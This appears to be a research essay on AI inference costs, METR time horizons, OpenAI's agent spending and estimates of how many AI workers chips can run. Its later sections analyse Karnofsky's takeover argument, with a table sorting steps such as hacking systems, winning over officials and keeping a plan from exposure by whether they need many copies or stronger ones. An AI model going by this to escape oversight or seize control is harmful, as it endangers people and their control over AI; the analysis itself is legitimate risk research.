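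Even his pessimistic exchange rate implies that reinforcement learning reduces the compute needed for a task the model can already do. If ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth three times as many tokens, the better-trained model needs only a third as many tokens for the same result. OpenAI reported a change in this direction in late 2025, when its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than the previous version on a software test with 30% fewer thinking tokens at medium effort. The same release added an extra-high effort setting that let users choose more thinking than before.

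### Putting an hourly wage on an agent

METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It had been growing exponentially for years when Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked what the work cost. If C is the cost of an attempt at a task as long as the model's time horizon H, then:

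**hourly cost = C ÷ H**

If tasks become three times longer each year and the cost of doing them also triples, the cost per human-equivalent hour stays the same. It rises only if the cost grows faster than task length.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model until it stops improving and sometimes goes far past that point. He used a METR chart from the evaluation of GPT-5 instead. It has a curve for each model, with cost on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. His method has three steps:

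1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost. If the hourly cost is w, then H = C ÷ w, which makes a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs.
2. Find the line furthest to the left that still touches a model's curve. The point where it touches is the model's cheapest hour of work, which Ord calls the sweet spot. At that point, spending 1% more extends the time horizon by 1%.
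3. Find where the curve flattens. Ord marks the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only 1%. He calls this the saturation point and admits that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

The hourly cost is lowest at the sweet spot because, by that point, the return on an extra dollar has fallen to the average return on all the dollars spent so far. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing returns begin, but strictly, the return on each extra dollar starts to fall before that.

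| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | about $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | Full time horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
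| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 | |

Running GPT-5 on a two-hour task costs about 25 times as much as running it on a 45-minute one, though the task is less than three times as long. The models' sweet spots differ by a factor of 100 in cost, but their time horizons differ by a factor of only about 15.

These costs are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail at the time horizon. If a company pays for the failures too, o3 costs about $1,050 for each finished task of an hour and a half, or $700 per human-equivalent hour. An engineer would do the same task for $180. The same adjustment raises Grok 4's lowest cost per human-equivalent hour to $0.80, which is still 1/150 of the engineer's hourly cost.

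Ord found a weak positive correlation between the length of a model's tasks and its hourly cost, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference explains part of METR's trend. Two months later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he more cautiously called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

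The later description is closer to what the chart supports. Ord had few models to work with, and he plotted their costs against their time horizons, not their release dates. Some curves also turned upward at the end because some models didn't submit an answer until they had almost run out of budget. METR appears to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an unusually expensive model. Ord noticed that these prices looked too high and suggested that the true costs might be several times lower. When METR later published a similar chart that counted tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller.

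o3 and GPT-5 have the highest hourly costs in the table, but their prices are doubtful. Grok 4 was trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, yet at its sweet spot it cost the same per hour as Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wasn't a reasoning model. Ord's figures therefore don't show that reasoning in itself made an hour of work more expensive. A model's hourly cost does rise steeply when a company pushes it to the longest tasks it can do, and Grok 4's rose more than thirtyfold between the sweet spot and the plateau.

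### What METR's curves leave out

Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length until the task gets close to the limit of what the model can do. In this range, doubling the length doubles the cost for both a person and the AI, so the AI's cost as a share of the human cost doesn't change. Past that limit, the AI's cost grows much faster than task length. For example, the model might need eight times as much compute to double its time horizon, which would quadruple the hourly cost. Better models extend the range in which cost stays proportional to task length.

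Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind and so didn't depend on AI becoming more expensive relative to people. He thinks there were exceptions, probably including some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he illustrated the argument with invented data, so it is a hypothesis about what the real curves look like.

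Ord replied that the early part of the real curves is even steeper than Greenblatt assumes. Some have a slope of about 5 or more. At a slope of 5, doubling the compute multiplies the time horizon by 32, so the compute per human-equivalent hour falls by a factor of 16. He also noted that the curves of successive OpenAI models cross. With a small token budget, o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5, although the newer models had more reinforcement learning. A newer model could therefore be the worse choice for a buyer with a small budget.

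Greenblatt then objected that the curves show what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off at each level of spending, although the agent hadn't been trying to do its best within that amount. An agent that plans to finish a task just as its budget runs out appears to achieve nothing at any smaller budget, even if it could have worked faster. GPT-5 behaved like this. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best possible result at each cost.

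The cutoffs can also inflate the hourly cost of long tasks, because a cutoff is the most an agent may spend on a task and many runs finish for less. Suppose METR lets an agent spend up to $10. It finishes most one-hour tasks for $1, but a few four-hour tasks take the whole $10. Succeeding on those longer tasks might raise its time horizon from 1 hour to 1.5 hours. Ord's method divides $10 by 1.5 and gets $6.67 an hour, although the agent did the short tasks for $1 an hour and the long ones for $2.50. Failed runs may use the whole budget, which would reduce this inflation. The figures near the end of each curve, including the $350 for o3, are therefore poor estimates of what a company would pay for typical work.

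Epoch AI has a different objection to the December analysis. All of Ord's models were among the best available when they came out, so his data can't show how much cheaper the same capability became afterwards. However, Ord had already written that people might have to wait for costs to fall after a model first reaches a given time horizon, and that he expected the wait to get longer.

Even at $700 per finished hour, the cost of o3's capability would fall to the engineer's $120 within 9 to 13 months if costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the range Epoch AI gives. The wait would be shorter if METR's estimated prices were too high, and longer if real work gets cheaper more slowly than test questions do. The wait would grow over time only if each new model started out more expensive, relative to a person, than the one before, which is the part of Ord's case with the weakest evidence.

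### Tasks that more compute could not reach

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how newer models' scores rise with the number of tokens they use. It found that tests with small token budgets may miss abilities that appear only at larger ones, and that this may become more of a problem as models improve. The gains between model generations came mainly from being able to do more tasks, and to do them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

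This suggests that much of the growth in spending comes from new tasks. It also means a new frontier model may not save much on tasks the old one could already do. METR (2026), in a note on how to measure ability, quotes a study of simulated cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues in which newer models made faster progress with their first tokens and probably also had deeper skills.

In July 2026, METR compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (*Expenditure Horizon*, METR 2026). The record was already below a minute and a half when the agents started. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and an agent would make the same amount of progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

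To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two frequent contributors. Their answers implied that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and called the estimate highly uncertain. It also made six long runs with different AI models. After more than $10,000 of spending, their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000.

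OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their apparent gains came from random variation in the training times and disappeared when METR measured their final versions again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. A human-equivalent hour on this problem therefore had no price for the older models, because they produced nothing useful in runs this long. The newer models could do only a little of the work before a person became better value for money.

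An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 has sped up the training by about 1.2% by the time it has spent that much. If it kept going until it had spent $10,000 but made no further progress, it would have done 20 hours of human work at $500 an hour. Another run wouldn't necessarily help. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so doubling the spending doesn't double the gain. Copies of a model share blind spots, as they do in repeated sampling.

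Inference isn't always the main cost. In most of this test's runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to experiments, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to a lot of hardware. METR expects that a more efficient setup would cost less but probably wouldn't let the agents find bigger improvements. The result comes from a single problem and covers only agents working alone. An agent that helps a person could be worth more than its expenditure horizon suggests.

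### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a company uses agents when its staff can run as many as they find useful. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges outside developers, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) interprets the gap as a sign that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly.

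The median had been close to zero in February. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that OpenAI's chart climbs steeply from late July. The chart shows about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

This growth could reflect more work rather than more compute per human-equivalent hour. OpenAI reports that researchers gave agents more work of every kind and that long tasks became more common. Agents also seem to have taken over some of the help that people used to ask colleagues for. Several teams saw attendance fall at their help sessions for researchers, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from more tasks, longer tasks or more tokens per task.

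The page's figures allow a rough estimate of what an agent costs per hour of running. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of running time. The top tenth of people spend at least $7,000 a day each and the next 40% at least $600, so the average is at least $940 a day per person, or at least $38 for every hour an agent runs. The cost per human-equivalent hour depends on how much work the agent does in that time. It is about $10 if the agent does four hours of human work per hour of running, and about $76 if it does half an hour's worth.

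At $120 an hour, $600 pays for 5 hours of an engineer's time, and $7,000 pays for about 58. If a researcher uses $7,000 of inference a day, the agents therefore have to do more than a normal week's work every day to cost no more than engineers doing the same work. The threshold is lower for OpenAI, because it pays for the chips rather than the list price.

It isn't clear that the agents do that much work. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could debug a program for $1 to $10 per hour of human work. At those rates, $600 a day per researcher would buy 60 to 600 hours, the equivalent of at least seven full-time assistants. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. Either research work costs far more per human-equivalent hour than simple debugging, or much of the money goes to unsuccessful attempts.

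An hourly comparison may also leave out part of what OpenAI is paying for. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader objected that valuing tasks at human wages implausibly makes a two-hour task worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task. A laboratory might pay more than an engineer's wage for a result that arrives overnight.

People still do some of the work on the agents' longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. If an agent uses $60 of tokens on a six-hour task and a researcher whose time costs $120 an hour steps in twice for 15 minutes each time, the interventions add another $60 and double the cost of the task. The agent saves 5.5 hours of human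 work instead of 6, so the compute per hour saved rises by only 9%. The researcher's time would limit the number of agents long before the chips did, since a person who spends half an hour on each such task can supervise at most 16 in an eight-hour day.

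## How the choice changes estimates of the AI population

Most estimates of how many AIs could exist are based on the chips alone, not on how many agents people can supervise. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects the chips that train a powerful future model to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Both figures depend on how much compute a copy needs for a task, which changes when a developer picks a different model or a longer chain of reasoning.

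### Fewer copies on launch day

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord argues that longer reasoning would shrink the AI population. A developer needs a vast number of chips to train a frontier model, and can then use the same chips to run a very large number of copies at launch. But if the new model owes its ability to using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as they could if the ability had come from more pre-training.

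Ord compares the two routes with a rule of thumb:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

By this rule, 100 times as much inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 25 times as much. A developer that chose pre-training would need about 25 times as many chips to finish in the same time, and it could then run the model on all of them. If compute per use grows with the square root of training compute, as Villalobos and Atkinson estimate, each copy would need about five times as much compute as before, so the developer could launch with about five times as many copies as last time. A developer that relied on longer reasoning could launch with a hundredth as many as last time, so the gap would be closer to 500-fold than 100-fold.

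The 1% figure also assumes that every task needs the extra compute. Ord himself notes that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on something intuitive. If a share f of tasks needs 100 times the compute and the rest need no more than before, the chips can handle this fraction of the old number of tasks:

**1 ÷ (1 − f + 100f)**

The launch population shrinks to about 9% of its original size if one task in ten is hard, and to about half if one in a hundred is. It shrinks to 1% only if people use the model entirely on hard problems.

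Ord also argues that if the first human-level systems cost much less than human labor, their developer could deploy them at a large profit and use the money to rent more chips and run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference could make the systems up to ten times more expensive to use, which would slow this loop or stop it from starting. There might be a period when human-level AI exists but costs more than the people it could replace. Researchers could then study its safety, and governments could see it working, before it changed much. Ord admits that "human-level" is a blurry idea, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and suggests considering each job separately. The results could differ widely, since his later estimates of hourly costs, based on METR's curves, ranged from $0.40 to $350 depending on the model and the task.

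All this applies only if developers use the extra inference after launch. Ord also considers what happens if they use it during training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program played 25,000 games against itself, calling its neural network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. Training then taught the network to choose the same moves without the search, and the process repeated with the improved network. A developer that managed this with language models could launch a model that had much of the benefit of long reasoning and was still cheap to run, so the developer wouldn't have to run fewer copies.

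### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the best-known forecast that relies on this kind of compression. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean expected the company to use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, and estimated how many copies that would support in each quarter of 2027.

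| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Model size (parameters) | Assumed ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | Superhuman coder |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | Superhuman coder |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | Superintelligence |

The number of copies doubles and each copy gets faster, so the fleet's daily output rises from about 6 trillion tokens to about 22 trillion. At the earlier illustrative figure of 2 million tokens per human-equivalent day, that is an increase from 3 million workers to 11 million. The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at 500 words per second by the end of 2027, which is about 2.6 times the output in the table. Part of the difference may be that the table gives averages for a whole quarter.

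Dean also explains why a company can't have both more copies and faster ones. He imagines 1,000 specialized chips, each with enough memory for one set of parameters. To write a token for every copy in its batch, a chip has to read the parameters once (5 terabytes for a 10-trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter) and each copy's stored text (about 25 gigabytes).

- With 440 copies on each chip, the chip reads 16 terabytes per round, and each copy gets 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies and write about 20 million tokens a second between them.
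- With ten chips sharing the work for only ten copies, each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips then run just 1,000 copies and write about 1.35 million tokens a second.

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces total output by about 93%. Dean assumes the company would value speed and the number of copies about equally in 2027, then favor speed in 2028 as extra copies became less useful.

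Distillation does little to raise the number of copies in this forecast. The fourth-quarter figures are consistent with six chips running 360 copies that share one set of parameters. In each round, the chips would read 1 terabyte of parameters and 9 terabytes of stored text. A model five times larger would raise the total only from 10 terabytes to 14, and each copy would write about 310 tokens a second instead of 430. Dean seems to have kept the stored text the same size for the smaller model, but a smaller model usually stores less, so he may have understated the gain from distillation.

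Distillation removes the choice between number and quality in the forecast. Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human's. He attributes this to an explosion in the efficiency of AI methods, which the AI researchers themselves would bring about. He takes this assumption from the scenario rather than deriving it from data on compute, and the improvement it implies is much faster than any measured so far. The cost of a fixed capability has fallen quickly, but in those measurements the cheap model matched the previous year's best model and did not overtake the current one.

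In *AI 2027*, research therefore speeds up mainly because the AI researchers get better rather than more numerous. In Dean's table, AI speeds up the company's research by a factor of 4 in the first quarter and 2,000 in the fourth. That factor grows 500-fold, while the fleet's token output rises less than fourfold.

### Recalculating the 7 million

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 offers a simpler way to see the effect of the choice. Changing the model or the amount of thinking multiplies the count by:

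**(saving per token × change in success rate) ÷ change in tokens per task**

The changes in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Denain and colleagues counted every job as done, so the last column compares each choice with their figure but doesn't correct it.

| Choice | Multiplier | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as Epoch AI estimated | 1 | 7 million |
| A model with tokens a tenth of the price, three times as many tokens and half the success rate | 10 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 1.7 | About 12 million |
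| Ten times as much thinking, which raises success from 50% to 80% | 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16 | About 1.1 million |

The cheaper model would lose its advantage if it needed more than five times as many tokens as the stronger one. Letting a model think ten times as much can't raise the number of workers the same chips supply if the model already succeeds on more than a tenth of its attempts, because success can't rise above 100%. It can raise the number on tasks where the model almost always fails. For example, if ten times as much thinking lifted success from 5% to 60%, the same chips would supply 20% more workers.

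The two alternatives differ by a factor of ten, and both fall well inside Epoch AI's range of 400,000 to 300 million. Whatever the true starting figure is, the company's choice of model and reasoning effort raises or lowers it by the same factor.

If people have to check the work, the model that thinks ten times longer can supply the most workers, even though it supplies the fewest when the estimate is based on chips alone. Suppose each task takes a person an hour to do and five minutes to check, and 100,000 reviewers are available. They can check 9.6 million answers in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time, they accept 4.8 million hours of work, equal to 600,000 workers. The cheap model, at 25%, supplies 300,000, and the model that thinks ten times longer, at 80%, supplies 960,000.

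How much each copy has to read affects the estimate even more than either choice in the table. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated what Kimi K2.6 could do if it ran on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column converts Epoch's results into a number of workers, assuming each produces 2 million output tokens a day.

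| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | About 860 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | About 260 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | About 22 million |

The count varies 40-fold across the rows, even though the chips and the model are the same. The bottom row is closest to an agent on a long job, but its count is too low for agents that keep their earlier work in memory instead of reprocessing it. An estimate of the number of AI workers based on a chatbot's speed on short questions will overstate how many could do long projects.

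### How fast the capacity is growing

The same analysis from May 2026 found that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Computing power grows at that rate and memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. In November, Epoch AI reported a faster rise for agents, 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1.

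The November figure uses an index of how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier work in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. New chips do especially well at this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity by mid-2026 but only half of the world's peak computing power. The index doesn't capture how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted output. The growth rate could still be right if other chips fall short by a similar proportion.

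Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. The move from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but the next step, to the Vera Rubin generation, should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Dean's forecast in *AI 2027* that the world's stock would grow about 2.1-fold that year was too low.

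Multiplying the growth in capacity by the fall in the price of AI counts better hardware twice, because better chips explain part of the fall in price and the 3.4-fold growth in capacity already includes them. The calculation should multiply capacity growth only by the saving from better methods, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about threefold a year. The table shows how the mistake grows if one uses Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall in cost instead.

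| Growth in the number of AI workers on a fixed kind of task | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity × better methods (3.4 × 3) | About 10 times | About 1,100 times |
| Capacity × falling prices (3.4 × 13) | About 44 times | About 86,000 times |

Even the smaller total may include some double counting. The November index includes the speed chips gain from using less precise numbers, and some of the threefold saving from better methods probably comes from that speedup too.

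At a rate of ten times a year, Ord's hundredfold loss of copies would disappear in two years for any particular capability. But if running the best model becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as Gundlach and colleagues found on their tests, 3.4 times the capacity would run about as many frontier workers as a year earlier, or far fewer. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, well ahead of supply. It expected people willing to pay to bid up the price of frontier models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. The total population could then grow quickly while the share running the strongest model shrank.

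Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a summary of its research, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If the estimate of 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* is based on the same chips, switching to the cheaper model multiplies the population by 11 to 58, which is as much as two to three years of growth in capacity.

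### The argument from numbers

These counts matter most to people who worry that AI could take control from humanity. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could do this through their numbers even if they were only about as capable as people. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so whoever built the first such system could, he estimated, use its training chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies worked together and had goals that conflicted with ours, they could earn money, win over human allies, do research and build up military power somewhere out of reach.

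The size of the population comes from another division:

**copies for a year = training compute ÷ compute one copy uses in a year**

Dean's inputs give a much smaller answer than Karnofsky's. For early 2027 he projected a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP and a model with 10 trillion parameters, which needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token. At 2 million tokens per human-equivalent day, one AI worker uses about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The compute used for the training run could therefore run about 1.4 million AI workers for a year, or twice that if the chips run the model at lower precision. Using a distilled model with 2 trillion parameters would raise the 1.4 million to about 7 million, while having the original model do ten times as much thinking would lower it to about 140,000.

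A population of 1.4 million skilled workers is enormous for one company but small next to humanity. It could be larger, because a developer also owns chips that it doesn't use for training, and its stock of chips keeps growing. But running hundreds of millions of copies of a frontier model would take most of the chips in the world, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. One model could reach that many copies only by taking over other companies' chips or with cooperation from other models. Stealing a model doesn't help much either because, as Ord notes, a thief still has to pay for the inference, which is most of the cost for a model that reasons at length.

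However, Karnofsky's conclusion that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies. A few million tireless copies that share information instantly might be enough for some of the steps he describes. The more important question is whether those steps need many workers or highly capable ones.

### Which steps numbers can supply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways an artificial mind could surpass us. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. An inference budget can be spent on faster copies, which moves toward speed superintelligence, on more copies, which moves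 toward the collective kind, or on a stronger model, which moves toward the quality kind.

Bostrom argues that a collective does best on problems with parts that workers can solve in parallel and check independently. This matches the evidence on repeated sampling and teams, where extra copies helped if a program could check the answers or the parts of a task didn't depend on each other. The table applies those findings to steps in an argument like Karnofsky's, based on a judgment about what each step requires, not an experiment on the whole sequence.

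| Step | What it needs more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money from routine work | Numbers | The jobs are separate, and tests or customers catch many of the failures |
| Trying common weaknesses on many computer systems | Numbers | One success may be enough, and it is obvious when an attempt works |
| Breaking into a well-defended system | Quality | A weak model's chance may be zero however often it tries |
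| Winning over a few people in important positions | Quality | There are few targets, and a failed attempt may warn the others |
| Carrying out a long plan with steps that can't be undone | Quality | One bad step can ruin the plan, as in Kremer's theory |
| Developing new technology | Both | Copies can run many experiments, but some steps have to wait for others |

Running more copies makes a plan harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per day of doing something that gives the plan away. With 1,000 independent copies, the chance of exposure on the first day is 63%. With 10,000, exposure is almost certain. If a stronger model cut each copy's daily risk to 0.001%, 1,000 copies would have only a 1% chance of exposure per day. Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a test that catches one copy may catch many, but a flaw that the test misses would be in every copy.

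Research is the hardest case, because some people expect AI researchers to speed up AI itself. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research output may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of factories and workers can double the output of goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

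Trammell identifies two limits on this. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so extra chips let a company run more series of experiments but don't shorten any one of them. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. He thinks AI would be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. This would give a large but limited one-time gain. Current copies also think too much alike. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

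A standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much the waiting matters. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of:

**1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

If 5% of the thinking has to happen in order, adding copies can make the job at most 20 times faster. In Dean's two ways of running 1,000 chips, the 440,000 slow copies write 15 times as many tokens in total as the 1,000 fast copies, so they would finish much sooner on work that splits up completely. But if 5% of the job is sequential, the fast copies finish it about 29 times sooner. Fast copies still have to wait for experiments that take a fixed time on the chips.

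Trammell thinks an explosion in technology is still probable despite these limits. He thinks its timing depends on how quickly better tools for coordinating researchers arrive, which few people have tried to measure. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the NanoGPT training program, and recording when the extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

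Weak copies could also build a stronger model. Bostrom similarly says that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A large population of moderately capable AIs is therefore less limited in the long run than at first. How long the change takes depends on Trammell's limits and on the time needed to train a new model.

### How quickly the mix can change

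A human workforce takes decades to become better educated, but a company can replace copies of one AI model with copies of another in minutes. At 4 bits each, the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. A group of chips that can load 10 gigabytes a second could load the model in under a minute, and a 10-trillion-parameter model in a little over eight minutes. The company can also change the reasoning effort for each task without loading anything.

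Switching models takes longer when jobs are unfinished, because the new model can't use the text that the old one stored in memory and has to read each job from the beginning. Chips with too little memory also slow the switch, because they run large models badly even if they can load them quickly. Neither problem would delay a company for long if it had planned the switch.

A company can also split its compute unevenly between models. If OpenAI used 90% of its compute for the cheap alternative to GPT-5 in the recalculation and 10% for the long-thinking one, it would have about 10.5 million cheap workers and 112,000 strong ones. A strong worker uses about as much compute as ten cheap ones, so a fleet could keep nearly all of its workers and still use a strong model for the steps that need one.

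Ord describes a more extreme version, in which someone uses up to 100,000 times the usual inference on a few important tasks. If one task in a million gets that treatment, the total bill rises by only 10%. His estimate that a model could launch with 1% as many copies would then hardly apply, because few tasks would be slow and expensive. However, many methods stop improving with more compute, and Ord points out that getting past the plateau takes researchers' time. Below the plateau, his rule of thumb implies that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit that MIRI proposed, could perform like one trained with about 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

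A company's strongest model changes much more slowly than the number of copies the company runs. Dean allowed nearly a year, from April 2026 to March 2027, for the largest training run in his forecast, and about four or five months for each of the two upgrades after it.
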